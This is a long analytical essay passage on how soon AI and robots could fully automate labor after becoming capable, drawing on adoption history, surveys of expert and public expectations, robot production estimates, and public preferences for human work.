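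People can be slow to use an AI capability even when it is one click away. OpenAI's "thinking" models reason at length before they answer, and Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that hardly anyone was using them nearly a year after their release. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. The example supports both sides, because people were slow to change their habits, but the delay ended once they no longer had to.

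Narayanan concludes that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He and Kapoor say this holds even for AI that improves itself, because a better design can't remove the many obstacles to its use that lie outside the machine. Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though the harm from failing to modernize is obvious.

Some people at AI companies also expect reorganization to take time. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, said at Harvard in September 2026 that the range of tasks models can do on their own doubles every four to seven months. But firms have to make expensive changes before they benefit, according to *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* (Zhao 2026), a report in the Chinese financial press. A large company may keep its data behind internal barriers, and a better model may make little difference until somebody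 sorts the data and supplies the context.

But a machine that needs someone to prepare the data first isn't yet better than the employees who already know how to use that data, so by the survey's standard it can't do their job. Some of what looks like slow adoption today is therefore a lack of ability, and that part of the delay would be over by the time FAOL arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor also aren't describing a world that has reached FAOL. They consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and they accept that parts of their framework may need revision further in the future than they try to foresee.

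### Factories, telephone exchanges and elevators

Thomas Edison opened his first generating stations in the early 1880s. In 1899, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half (Paul David, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, 1990).

Factories took 40 years to adapt to electricity, Narayanan says in his keynote, and he expects something similar for AI. The delay was partly due to the buildings, which were laid out for steam power, with one large engine driving all the machines through shafts, gears and belts. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric power source and kept everything else, which Narayanan says did not work. The large gains came when they rearranged the factory around the assembly line, which they could do because electricity can go wherever it is needed. They also had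 to train and hire workers differently.

Telephone operators are a closer match to FAOL, because a machine took over most of what they did. Inventors developed automatic switching in the late 1880s and early 1890s, but the US telephone company AT&T only began to introduce it widely around 1920 and took until the late 1970s to finish. *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation*, by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, explains that AT&T's system had grown up around the operators. Almost every other part of the business depended on how they connected calls, so AT&T had to adapt the company and the technology to each other first.

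The change spread slowly across the country but came suddenly to the people in each exchange. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross find that ten years after a city switched over, its former operators were more likely than other working women to have left work or to be in lower-paid occupations. Young women who entered the labor market later found other jobs, such as secretarial or restaurant work, but at FAOL machines could do those jobs too.

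In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), James Bessen followed the roughly 270 occupations listed in the 1950 US census up to 2010. Some disappeared because demand fell, as with boarding-house keepers, and others because the technology they used became obsolete, as with telegraph operators. He attributes only one disappearance, that of the elevator operator, mainly to automation.

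All three cases suggest that machines replace people slowly, but they don't measure how long employers would take to adopt the machines after FAOL. Most of Bessen's occupations survived because machines could do only some of their tasks. Their history is evidence of how rarely a whole occupation became automatable in those 60 years, but it shows very little about what employers do once an occupation can be fully automated.

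The delays in adopting electricity and automatic telephone switching partly reflect the time it took for costs to fall. Feigenbaum and Gross find that automatic switching paid off at first only in large cities, and spread to smaller places as it became cheaper and the number of subscribers grew. In a small town in 1925, a machine could connect calls, but not more cheaply than an operator, so the operator's job there wasn't yet automatable by the survey's definition. Electricity also became much cheaper during the decades when factories adopted it. Since FAOL requires machines to be cheaper than workers from the start, the historical delays of 40 years or more overstate how long employers would take to adopt them after it.

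The delay between ability and use would probably be shorter if FAOL came late than if it came early, because employers don't wait until every occupation is automatable before they automate the first. In the 2023 survey, respondents expected machines to be able to drive trucks by the mid-2030s, but dated FAOL to 2116. If both dates were right, haulage firms would have had about 80 years to change their fleets before FAOL arrived, and only the last few occupations would still need automating. If FAOL came in 2045, soon after HLMI, firms in nearly every industry would have to reorganize at once.

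### Why competition could shorten the delay

People who expect a short delay point out that a firm that lets human work slow it down may lose to one that doesn't. Suppose a company automates everything except the job of the chief executive, who still has to approve each plan. If its machines work much faster than people, they sit idle most of the time until she approves the next plan. A rival that automates her job as well can decide, produce and change course sooner.

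Suppose a new product takes people 100 hours of work, and machines work 100 times as fast. If a firm keeps a person for five of those hours, the machines do the rest in just under one, for a total of almost six hours. A rival that uses only machines needs one hour. If machines become 1,000 times as fast as people, the first firm still needs just over five hours, while the rival needs six minutes. Keeping the person therefore puts the firm at a greater disadvantage as machines improve, since it goes from taking about six times as long as its rival to about 51 times as long.

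This only seems to contradict the O-ring model of production, in which the last person in a process can be the most valuable because she does her step better than a machine would. After FAOL, no one does, apart from the advantages of being human that the survey excludes, and a firm loses both speed and money by keeping her.

Competitive pressure varies by market. In some kinds of financial trading, the faster firm takes the profit. A couple planning a wedding don't care whether the seating plan takes six minutes or five hours, though they might care about the price. Tax offices and air traffic control have no rivals.

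The history of the telephone also gives the competition argument only limited support. Independent companies installed automatic exchanges long before AT&T did, as one would expect of smaller firms trying to win customers. But AT&T kept its operators for decades and remained by far the largest telephone company. A firm with enough market power can survive a costly bottleneck for a long time. There are some signs that AI is creating competitive pressure today. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* cites Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, who has heard from people in markets such as the Philippines that firms there use AI to lower prices, making it harder for US companies to compete. This evidence is anecdotal, and those firms still employ people.

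New firms could also avoid reorganization. An old insurance company has to retrain its staff, move its records and renegotiate its contracts before it can automate, while a new one can start with machines in every role. The delay then depends on how fast new firms win customers. If they take 10% of the remaining human-run business each year, they have half the market after about seven years and 90% after 22. At 30% a year, they have half after two years and 90% after about seven. Both sides could therefore agree that new firms will replace old ones and still differ by 15 years on when the change will be nearly complete.

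### Machines that can do the work of adoption

People had to redesign factories around the dynamo, persuade AT&T's managers to buy automatic switches, and teach subscribers to dial, because the machines couldn't do this work themselves. Much of the work of adopting AI is also somebody's job. OpenAI, for example, employs Forward Deployed Engineers, who work with customers such as the tractor manufacturer John Deere to put its models to use. By the definition of FAOL, machines could do this job better and more cheaply than the engineers, and could also do the jobs of the consultants who plan a reorganization and the programmers who move the old records.

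The table applies this to the three stages that come after a laboratory has improved its models:

| Stage | What slows it now | What would change after FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Engineers have to turn a model into something useful | Machines could do the engineering |
| Early adoption | Workers have to learn how to use the product | Nobody has to learn to operate a machine that does the whole job |
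| Reorganization | Firms have to change their structure, and governments their laws | Machines could plan the changes, but owners, voters and officials would still have to agree |

The first two stages could become much shorter. In the third, machines could speed up the planning but not necessarily the decisions, and automating physical work would also have to wait for factories to produce the robots. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about outside obstacles is strongest for this third stage. A machine could write an excellent plan for modernizing air traffic control in an afternoon, but a lack of good plans may not be what is delaying the modernization.

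*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their essay, objects to the use of precedents in general. It argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first but won't necessarily continue to resemble those of earlier technologies. The objection is sound, but it doesn't show that later effects will be fast. The best reason to expect fast effects is that AI could carry out its own installation, which none of the historical technologies could do.

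After FAOL, software companies and insurers would therefore probably need less than the 40 years that factories needed, because machines could do most of the work of switching to automation and new rivals could force them to switch. Public institutions could take longer than 40 years. Labor would not actually be fully automated until these slowest employers had switched too, even if most people had lost their jobs long before.

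### How far adoption has come

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. The share of US firms reporting AI use to the Census Bureau rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. *High hopes* (Klement, 2026) summarizes a survey of more than 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, which found that 69% of their companies used AI. The two surveys cover different firms and ask different questions, and a company can count as a user even if it uses AI very little. The executives' firms used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and only 7% reported more than five hours.

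The executives reported that AI had raised productivity by about 0.3% over three years and had not affected employment. Those in the United States expected it to reduce employment at their companies by 1.2% over the next three years, and those in the United Kingdom expected a reduction of 1.4%. The share of companies using AI in the United Kingdom nevertheless rose quickly, from 61% in early 2025 to 71% in January 2026.

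Survey data on workers show a similar pattern. Finance.ua's *ШІ вже використовують у 80% професій, але є важлива проблема*, a Ukrainian news report on US survey data, states that 45% of American adults under 65 used generative AI for work in May 2026. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used it, but the share exceeded 70% in only about one in six occupations.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call this adoption "widespread but shallow". They find that even among people who do the same task, usually fewer than half use AI for it. This is better evidence for the slow view than the low productivity figures are. The tools' lack of ability could explain why nobody in an occupation used AI, but it is less likely to fully explain why some workers use it and others with very similar work don't. Habit, training and employers' rules probably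 matter too.

These figures describe tools that workers can choose to use or ignore. When a machine does the whole job, only the employer has to be willing to use it. The figures are therefore a reasonable guide to the next few years, when most AI will assist people, but a poor one to what happens after FAOL.

Some employers replace people with machines before the machines do the work better. The Transformer article mentions a relative of its author who lost her job because AI could do it "worse for free".

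### What people believe about ability and about its effects

In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years because of AI. According to Transformer, Goldman Sachs expects unemployment to rise by about half a percentage point while workers adjust. It is unclear from these figures alone whether the two disagree about what AI will be able to do or about what will happen once it can. Two surveys from 2026 tried to separate these questions, and they seem at first to reach opposite conclusions.

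*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, compared the expectations of the US public with those of Anthropic's staff. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults in August 2026, and Anthropic asked 1,334 of its employees mostly the same questions. According to a detailed Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), respondents first estimated when AI would be technically able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, whether or not companies would use it. Separate questions covered adoption, how independently AI would work, how much time it would save, and how soon displaced workers would find new jobs.

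| | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work they expect AI to be able to do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| Say that tasks they use AI for take a quarter of the time or less | 26% | 59% |

(The figures for their own work cover only those US adults who have jobs, and the last row only those who use AI at work.)

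The staff and the public disagree sharply about AI's abilities. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues infer that the groups don't have different theories of the labor market. This suggests that if the public adopted the staff's view of AI's abilities, it would also adopt much of their view of AI's effects.

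A simpler reason for part of the difference is that the two groups do different work. Anthropic's employees mostly work at computers, while the US workforce includes cleaners, nurses and roofers. A roofer who expects AI to do 10% of his work by 2030 may agree completely with a programmer who expects it to do 75% of hers. The groups were even further apart on the Nobel question, which avoids this problem.

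Sacher and colleagues also fed each person's answers into an economic model. The median answer from the public implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, and the median from the staff implied 17.1%. According to the Korean summary, beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to this difference. Time saved depends partly on AI's ability and partly on how well people have learned to use the tools, so even this survey doesn't completely separate ability from use.

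*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about AI's economic effects. The study, by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, forecasters with excellent records and the general public. It described three levels of ability that AI might reach by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, outperforms all freelance software engineers and paralegals, and can run a robot in any home or factory. An ability counted only if a machine could match humans today on cost and reliability. The researchers told respondents that the scenarios described ability, not adoption, and that regulation, social norms or technical difficulties could delay use.

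Even in the rapid scenario, experts expected employment to change gradually. They forecast that the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, twenty years after machines surpass people at most tasks in that scenario. They attributed about half of the fall to AI, which amounts to around 10 million jobs, or roughly one worker in 18. They expected the economy to grow by about 4% a year in this scenario, compared with 2.5% in their overall forecasts.

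This is the closest either survey comes to a forecast of the delay between ability and use, and it clearly favors decades. The scenario falls short of HLMI, though, because "most" tasks leaves some for people, and displaced workers could move into those. The forecasts also aren't independent of the historical cases, since the economists' reasons for not expecting a sharper break included past growth rates, adoption delays and the usual pattern of earlier technologies. If AI differs from those technologies, the economists are making the same mistake as everyone else who relies on history.

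The two surveys can both be right because they cover different disagreements. Sacher and colleagues compare one company's staff with the public, two groups with very different views of what AI will be able to do. Karger and colleagues explain differences among experts, who have more similar views about ability but still disagree about its effects. In their study, views varied far more within each group than between groups.

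AI's social effects may also be harder to predict than its abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2021 essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, tried to predict what AI would be like in 2026. They found his predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has conceded.

Even the most dramatic scenarios for the next few years fall far short of full automation. NDTV Profit's *Claude-Parent's Stark Warning* describes three that Anthropic published in September 2026. In the extreme one, AI affects half of knowledge workers' tasks, automates nine-tenths of the work it affects, and creates no new tasks for these workers. Unemployment reaches 11.9% by 2030, so about seven in eight people in the labor force still have jobs. The economy grows by 15.4% a year, less than the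 17.1% implied by the median answers of Anthropic's staff.

### Observations that would favor each side

The most informative case would be an occupation in which machines clearly outperform people and cost less, while most employers still rely on people. Researchers could then measure how long it takes for employment to fall. Truck driving may be the first large example, if the survey's respondents are right about the 2030s. The table lists this and three other things to watch:

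| What to watch | Would favor decades | Would favor years |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in an occupation that machines can do better and more cheaply | Most of the jobs remain ten years later | Most of the jobs disappear within a few years |
| New firms with almost no staff | They stay small or have to hire as they grow | They take large markets from older firms |
| The time a company needs to put a new AI system to use | It stays about the same as models improve | It falls with each generation of models |
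| Differences in AI use among people with the same job | They persist even when the tools are cheap and reliable | They disappear soon after the tools become reliable |

Researchers could make the third observation now, without waiting for FAOL. If AI can do the work of adoption, companies should need fewer engineers and consultants to install each new system. The fast view would look less likely if models kept getting better at programming while the average company took just as long to connect them to its records.

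The first observation would require people to agree on when a machine had become good enough to do the whole job. Otherwise, they could always blame a slow decline in employment on the machine's remaining faults. To help with this, Narayanan and Kapoor's research group plans to turn its Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into a warning system that detects when agents become capable enough to transform a field. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such moments to test their own views about outside obstacles much more severely.

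New models are weaker evidence of how soon use will follow ability than people tend to assume. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts slow effects even if AI continues to improve quickly. Its authors therefore found it strange that interest in the paper rose after GPT-5 disappointed many users, and they don't think a breakthrough should count against their view. Low unemployment is also weak evidence while machines still can't do most whole jobs, because it is expected both by those who think use will follow within years and by those who think it will take decades.

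## Physical work: when robots could do it and how long building them would take

The dates of HLMI and FAOL depend on when machines can do manual work well. Actual full automation also depends on how long it takes to build enough robots. A company can copy bookkeeping software to every office in the world within days, but each robot that lays roof tiles has to be manufactured.

### Software for tasks, bodies for occupations

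Manual work counts toward both milestones, but a respondent who reads "every task" may think only of translation, programming and exams, because researchers often test AI on these. The word "occupation" brings to mind people, many of whom work with their hands. In their 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues name this difference as a possible cause of the gap between the forecasts, but the journal version leaves it out.

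If they are right, the HLMI date is in effect a forecast for cognitive work and should be compared with milestones that deliberately exclude manual work. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, for example, covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical. A forecaster who uses that definition can date AGI to 2035 and FAOL to 2060 without contradiction, because only FAOL requires automating the work of roofers and nurses.

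However, the dates that respondents gave for physical work suggest that this misunderstanding explains only a small part of the gap. These are the 50% dates from the 2023 survey:

| Physical task or occupation | 50% date |
|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee | By 2033 |
| Assemble any LEGO set from instructions, using non-specialized hardware | By 2033 |
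| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets on two robot legs | By 2033 |
| Truck driver | About the mid-2030s |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2040 |
| Surgeon | After 2050 |

Respondents expected robots to be able to wire a house seven years before HLMI. If they had put FAOL in 2116 because robots are hard to build, they should have given much later dates for at least some physical tasks. Building a robot that is also better and cheaper than an electrician would take longer, but it would be odd to expect that to take another 70 years.

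### What robots can do now

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) reports that robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. He doesn't say whether they fold as fast as a shop employee, the speed the survey requires.

Laundry is also an unusually easy manual task for a robot. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on how engineers teach it. A person steers the robot through a 10- to 30-second activity hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to imitate the recordings. This works for towels and T-shirts because the robot only has to open and close its grip, can see whether it is holding the cloth, and can be off by a centimeter or more. Holson has proposed harder tests that any eight-year-old could pass, such as hanging up a dress shirt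 that has one sleeve inside out, or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand.

An electrician has to push cables through spaces she can't see into and tighten small screws without stripping them. A robot's ability to fold T-shirts is therefore weak evidence that robots will soon be able to wire houses, and the later date respondents gave for wiring seems reasonable.

Driving is further along. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* considers Waymo's self-driving technology basically ready, but expects that most taxis won't be driverless for years. Brooks pointed out in 2025 that people still monitor driverless cars remotely and occasionally send them instructions. Both milestones require machines to work unaided, so a taxi that needs this help wouldn't qualify. A driverless truck would also still need somebody to secure the load.

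Most robots that do paid work don't look like people. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an Epoch AI report, estimate how many robots of each type companies made in 2025:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | Research and marketing |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | Inspection, security and surveillance |
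| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | Electronics and car factories |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | Mostly vacuuming floors |

Humanoid production is growing fastest, but Denain and Rivière write that most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*, Agility Robotics expected to ship only "hundreds" of its Digit robots in 2025, although its Oregon factory could build more than 10,000 a year. The lack of work humanoids can do, rather than factory capacity, currently seems to limit how many are deployed.

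### Whether better AI would solve robotics

Binder argues that poor control has always limited what robots can do. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance. Machines could do skilled work when people controlled them. Operators began using remote manipulators to handle radioactive material in the late 1940s, and have since built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. Binder expects an AI that can do every remote job to be able to operate robots, because jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require it to reason about space and predict how objects will move.

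Brooks thinks hands and touch are separate problems. He writes that nobody has made jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for industry, so most robots still use two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. In an experiment he describes from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled and took four times as long. Her intelligence was unchanged, so it evidently didn't make up for the missing touch.

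But she had no time to adapt. Binder notes that amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have no sense of touch. A reader of Brooks's essay brought up a woman who was born without touch, lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk and that her dexterity is far from what factory work or nursing requires. Simple grippers may therefore be enough for a lot of manual work but not for the full range that FAOL requires.

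Brooks also thinks companies are collecting the wrong data. In his view, machines learned to recognize speech, label images and write text because engineers already knew how to record these things in a form that kept the important information. There is no comparable way to record touch. Tesla and Figure are training their humanoids on videos of people at work, which show where the hands go but not what they feel. Brooks expects profitable use of humanoids, even ones with minimal dexterity, to be more than ten years away. He thinks it is a fantasy to expect them to replace all manual workers within decades.

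Brooks weakens this argument himself by conceding that language models mastered language without experience of the real world, which researchers had long expected a machine to need. With enough video, robots might likewise learn how hard to grip. Brooks also has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment.

Brooks criticizes humanoid robots, but HLMI and FAOL can be reached with any kind of machine. He expects many specialized robots in 15 years, with wheels, grippers, suction cups and extra arms. Binder doesn't think robots have to look like people either, and expects factories to redesign their work around machines. So the two agree more about factories than about hospitals and homes, where the work involves people's bodies and therefore can't be reorganized as freely.

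Robots in those places also have to be safe to stand next to. Brooks explains that doubling a walking robot's height gives it about eight times the mass, and that it then needs at least eight times the energy to keep its balance. If it falls, its metal legs can badly injure someone, so he advises people to stay at least three meters away from a full-size one. A robot that might crush its patient can't do a nurse's job better than a nurse, so the safety problem is partly a lack of ability.

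To test whether control is the obstacle, experienced electricians could try to wire a house by operating today's best robots remotely. If they succeeded, the hardware would be good enough and only the AI controlling it would need to improve. If they failed because they couldn't feel the cable, a smarter AI would probably have the same trouble until the robots had better hands and sensors. AI could help design these, but engineers would still have to build and test them, which takes longer than running software.

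If respondents had only software in mind when they dated HLMI, Binder's view would imply a gap of a few years between HLMI and FAOL. Brooks's view could justify a gap of several decades, but respondents who shared his pessimism are unlikely to have thought a robot could wire a house by 2040.

### What a robot has to cost

Both milestones also require machines to be cheaper than workers. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock. If it had only 40 hours of work a week, it would take 25 weeks. In a country where the worker costs $1 an hour, the same robot would need more than three years of nonstop work. These figures exclude electricity, repairs and computing.

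Fortune (2026) puts the current price of a factory robot at $35,000, and Binder cites about $13,500 for a child-sized humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree. Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* puts the cost of a humanoid at about $100,000 and assumes that it falls by 20% each time production doubles. After ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase in production, a humanoid would cost around $11,000. In rich countries, price therefore looks like a smaller obstacle than dexterity.

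### Building a billion robots

Imagine that FAOL has just arrived, because engineers have finished a robot that can do any manual job better and more cheaply than people, and software can already do everything else. Now assume that replacing all manual workers takes a billion robots, that factories make 100,000 in the first year, that output doubles every year, and that no robots wear out. Factories make 200,000 in the second year and 400,000 in the third. The total after N years is

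100,000 × (2^N − 1)

This reaches a billion after a little over 13 years, so manual work would actually be automated in the fourteenth year. If output doubles only every two years, reaching a billion takes about 24 years.

All of these inputs are assumptions. A billion may be too many, since a robot that works day and night could replace about four people who work 40 hours a week. It may also be too few, because billions of people do physical work and some jobs need a machine only at certain hours. The starting output is about six times the 16,000 humanoids that companies made in 2025. The table shows how many years it would take to build a billion robots from different starting points:

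| Output in the first year | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every year | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 9 | 16 | 29 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 13 | 24 |
| 1 million | 6 | 10 | 17 |

The doubling time matters more than the starting point. With yearly doubling, starting with ten times as many robots saves only about three years.

Published forecasts are in the slower part of this range. Morgan Stanley estimates that there could be over a billion humanoids by 2050, according to IEEE Spectrum. To get there from 16,000 in 2025, output would have to double about every 21 months. Fortune reports that Bank of America forecasts 3 billion by 2060. The speaker in Asterisk expects that going from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable, easily repaired robots will take 10 to 20 years.

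Todd thinks companies could reach a billion robots within five years by converting car factories, though he adds that it could take much longer. Denain and Rivière find that the tightest limit on production is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. They estimate that a humanoid needs six reducers of one type. The world makes about 3 million of those a year, enough for only 500,000 robots even if every one went into humanoids.

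More dexterous robots would make this shortage worse. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand. Denain and Rivière write that if most manufacturers made hands that complex, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. So if Brooks is right that many jobs require much better hands, robots for those jobs would probably arrive later and also be slower to mass-produce.

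Denain and Rivière also consider what would happen if demand for robots surged at the end of 2027. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity, since a new factory takes at least six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. They think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If output then doubled every year, the total would reach a billion between about 2037 and 2040, ten to twelve years after the surge in demand.

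This could be too slow if governments treated robots as a wartime priority. In a reply to *How quickly could robots scale up?* on the forum LessWrong, Daniel Kokotajlo guesses that combat aircraft production in the Second World War grew tenfold in one or two years and then about doubled each year.

Respondents who misread FAOL as a question about adoption could have added one or two decades to their forecasts to allow time for building the robots. That is still well short of the 56-year gap between the two milestones in the 2024 survey.

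### Robots that build robots

Output could grow much faster once robots can do the work of making more robots. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) named their paper *The Industrial Explosion* after this feedback loop. They expect AI to master cognitive work first, because documents and computer records show how people do it, while data on physical work is expensive to collect.

In the first stage Davidson and Hadshar describe, AI directs human workers. A builder might wear a camera and get instant advice on each step, while former office workers move into manual jobs. They guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold, by making workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and by doubling the number of manual workers. An AGI that covers only non-physical occupations could already exist at this stage, but neither HLMI nor FAOL would have arrived, because people would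 still be doing the manual work.

Robots then take over the factory work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, although an appendix gives a few years. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Robots become easier to make as production grows, so Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate itself to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

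A stock of 100,000 robots that doubles every year reaches a billion in about 13 years. If the growth rate itself doubles after every three doublings of the stock, the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and so on, and the stock reaches a billion in about six years. It takes about eight years if the growth rate doubles after every five doublings, and about two if it doubles after every one.

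The faster results are hard to believe. Four and a half years into the six-year case, the number of robots would be doubling every three months, but even the fastest new factories now take six months to build. Davidson and Hadshar took their learning rates mostly from other industries and call their work a rough research note. But Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the expansion and that robots don't help build robots, so their slower figures may underestimate how fast production could grow in a world with very capable AI.

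Binder reaches a similar initial pace with a different method. He uses US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year with 2017 production methods. Reaching that point would take longer. If AGI arrived today, he expects robot production to go from near zero to tens of millions within a few years, and electricity generation to take about four years to double.

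This growth doesn't depend on FAOL. Binder points out that it requires machines to do construction, machining and assembly, but not to replace doctors or babysitters. Even if some production tasks still needed people, workers freed from automated tasks could do them for a while. Factories might therefore be making millions of robots a year while machines still couldn't do a nurse's job, so FAOL would not have arrived.

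## Work kept for people by law or by preference

Chess programs play better than any grandmaster and cost almost nothing to run, yet Magnus Carlsen still earns a living from chess. Many occupations could outlast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) in the same way, because the survey's definitions of both exclude any advantage people have simply from being human. Actual full automation would require that nobody be paid to work, even as a priest or goalkeeper, so it may come long after FAOL, or never.

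The exclusion is easy to overlook. FAOL, as AI Impacts defines it, requires a machine that plays the violin better and more cheaply than violinists do, even if no one would pay to hear it. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell writes that we should question the researchers' date for FAOL, or even rule FAOL out from first principles, because human performers are part of what makes a concert a concert. This is a good argument about actual full automation, but it doesn't apply to FAOL under AI Impacts' definition.

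### Three reasons to keep a person

Sometimes the human is part of the product, as with athletes and live performers. The exclusion clearly covers this case, since a machine can't be human, however capable it becomes. Taken literally, the exclusion also means that the occupation of chess player became automatable decades ago.

In other cases the law requires a person. The exclusion mentions only jurors, but it most naturally covers licensed signatories too. Some of these rules tie work to people more firmly than others. Jury service rests on the idea that fellow citizens should judge a defendant. Licensing rules mostly exist to keep out incompetent practitioners, and a legislature could decide to license a competent machine.

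The exclusion is least clear when customers prefer a person even though the result is no better. A patient may want a human doctor to tell her that she has cancer, even if a machine would say the same things just as kindly. A respondent who took this preference to mean that a machine can't fully do the doctor's job could conclude that FAOL will never arrive.

Few respondents seem to have done so, since hardly anyone answered "never" for FAOL in 2023. Clergy and judges also aren't in any of the five job families that respondents most often named as the last to become automatable. The HLMI definition has the same exclusion, so it can help explain the gap between the dates only if people applied it less consistently to occupations than to tasks.

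### Which jobs Americans would refuse to hand over

"Performance or Principle," a working paper by Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School, tries to separate doubts about what AI can do from objections to using it at all. The Harvard Business School AI Institute summarizes it in *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Friis and Riley asked 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Each person rated a sample of the occupations twice, first for AI as it is today and then for an imagined AI that does the job better than people and at lower cost. The second question is very close to asking what people would want after FAOL.

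Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58% when AI was described as better, faster and cheaper, so most resistance that depends on performance should fade as machines improve. But opposition to automating the work of clergy, childcare workers and therapists didn't change. Friis and Riley also built a scale for moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI for something is wrong whatever the benefits, and automating these occupations scored as repugnant. School psychologists and fraud examiners are in what they call friction zones, where AI can do the work but people object to its use on moral grounds. The reverse is true of cashiers and conveyor operators, whose work the public is ready to hand over before machines can do it.

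The 42% of occupations that still lacked support can't all be ones that people refuse to automate on principle, since Friis and Riley describe that group as small. Some respondents may not have believed in the imagined machine, or may have been thinking of the workers who would lose their jobs. People also don't object to AI as such. The Poznań University of Economics and Business paper *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* reports 94% to 96% support for AI as a tool that helps human workers.

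These percentages count occupations, not workers, so they don't show how many jobs the public would protect. The blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) quotes the paper's abstract, which reports 23,570 ratings from a sample matched to the census. That is ten ratings per person but only about 25 per occupation. If half of 25 raters support automating a job, the true share could easily be 30% or 70%. The overall pattern is therefore much more reliable than the result for any one occupation.

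Public disapproval also doesn't eliminate demand. If 70% of parents find a robot nanny repugnant, the other 30% can still hire one, and human nannies could lose almost a third of their market. Majority opposition would keep all of the work for people only if it led to a law against robot nannies.

### What people will pay for

The preference for human work seems to depend on what the product is for. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2020), in *Preference for human (vs. robotic) labor is stronger in symbolic consumption contexts*, found in six studies that people favor human over robotic labor more strongly for goods with symbolic value, meaning goods that express something about their beliefs or personality. They attribute this to a wish to own something unique, which people associate with human work. Consistent with this, the effect varied with how much a person needs to feel unique. The finding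 implies that people would care more about having a human design their wedding ring than about having a human pack their dishwasher tablets.

In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, reports an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel that supports the same conclusion. People bidding for art prints learned whether AI had been involved in making them and whether there was one copy or many. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made prints by 44% and of AI-made prints by 21%. Imas thinks buyers see anything AI makes as reproducible, however few copies exist. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he went further and said the number of copies made no difference for the AI prints.

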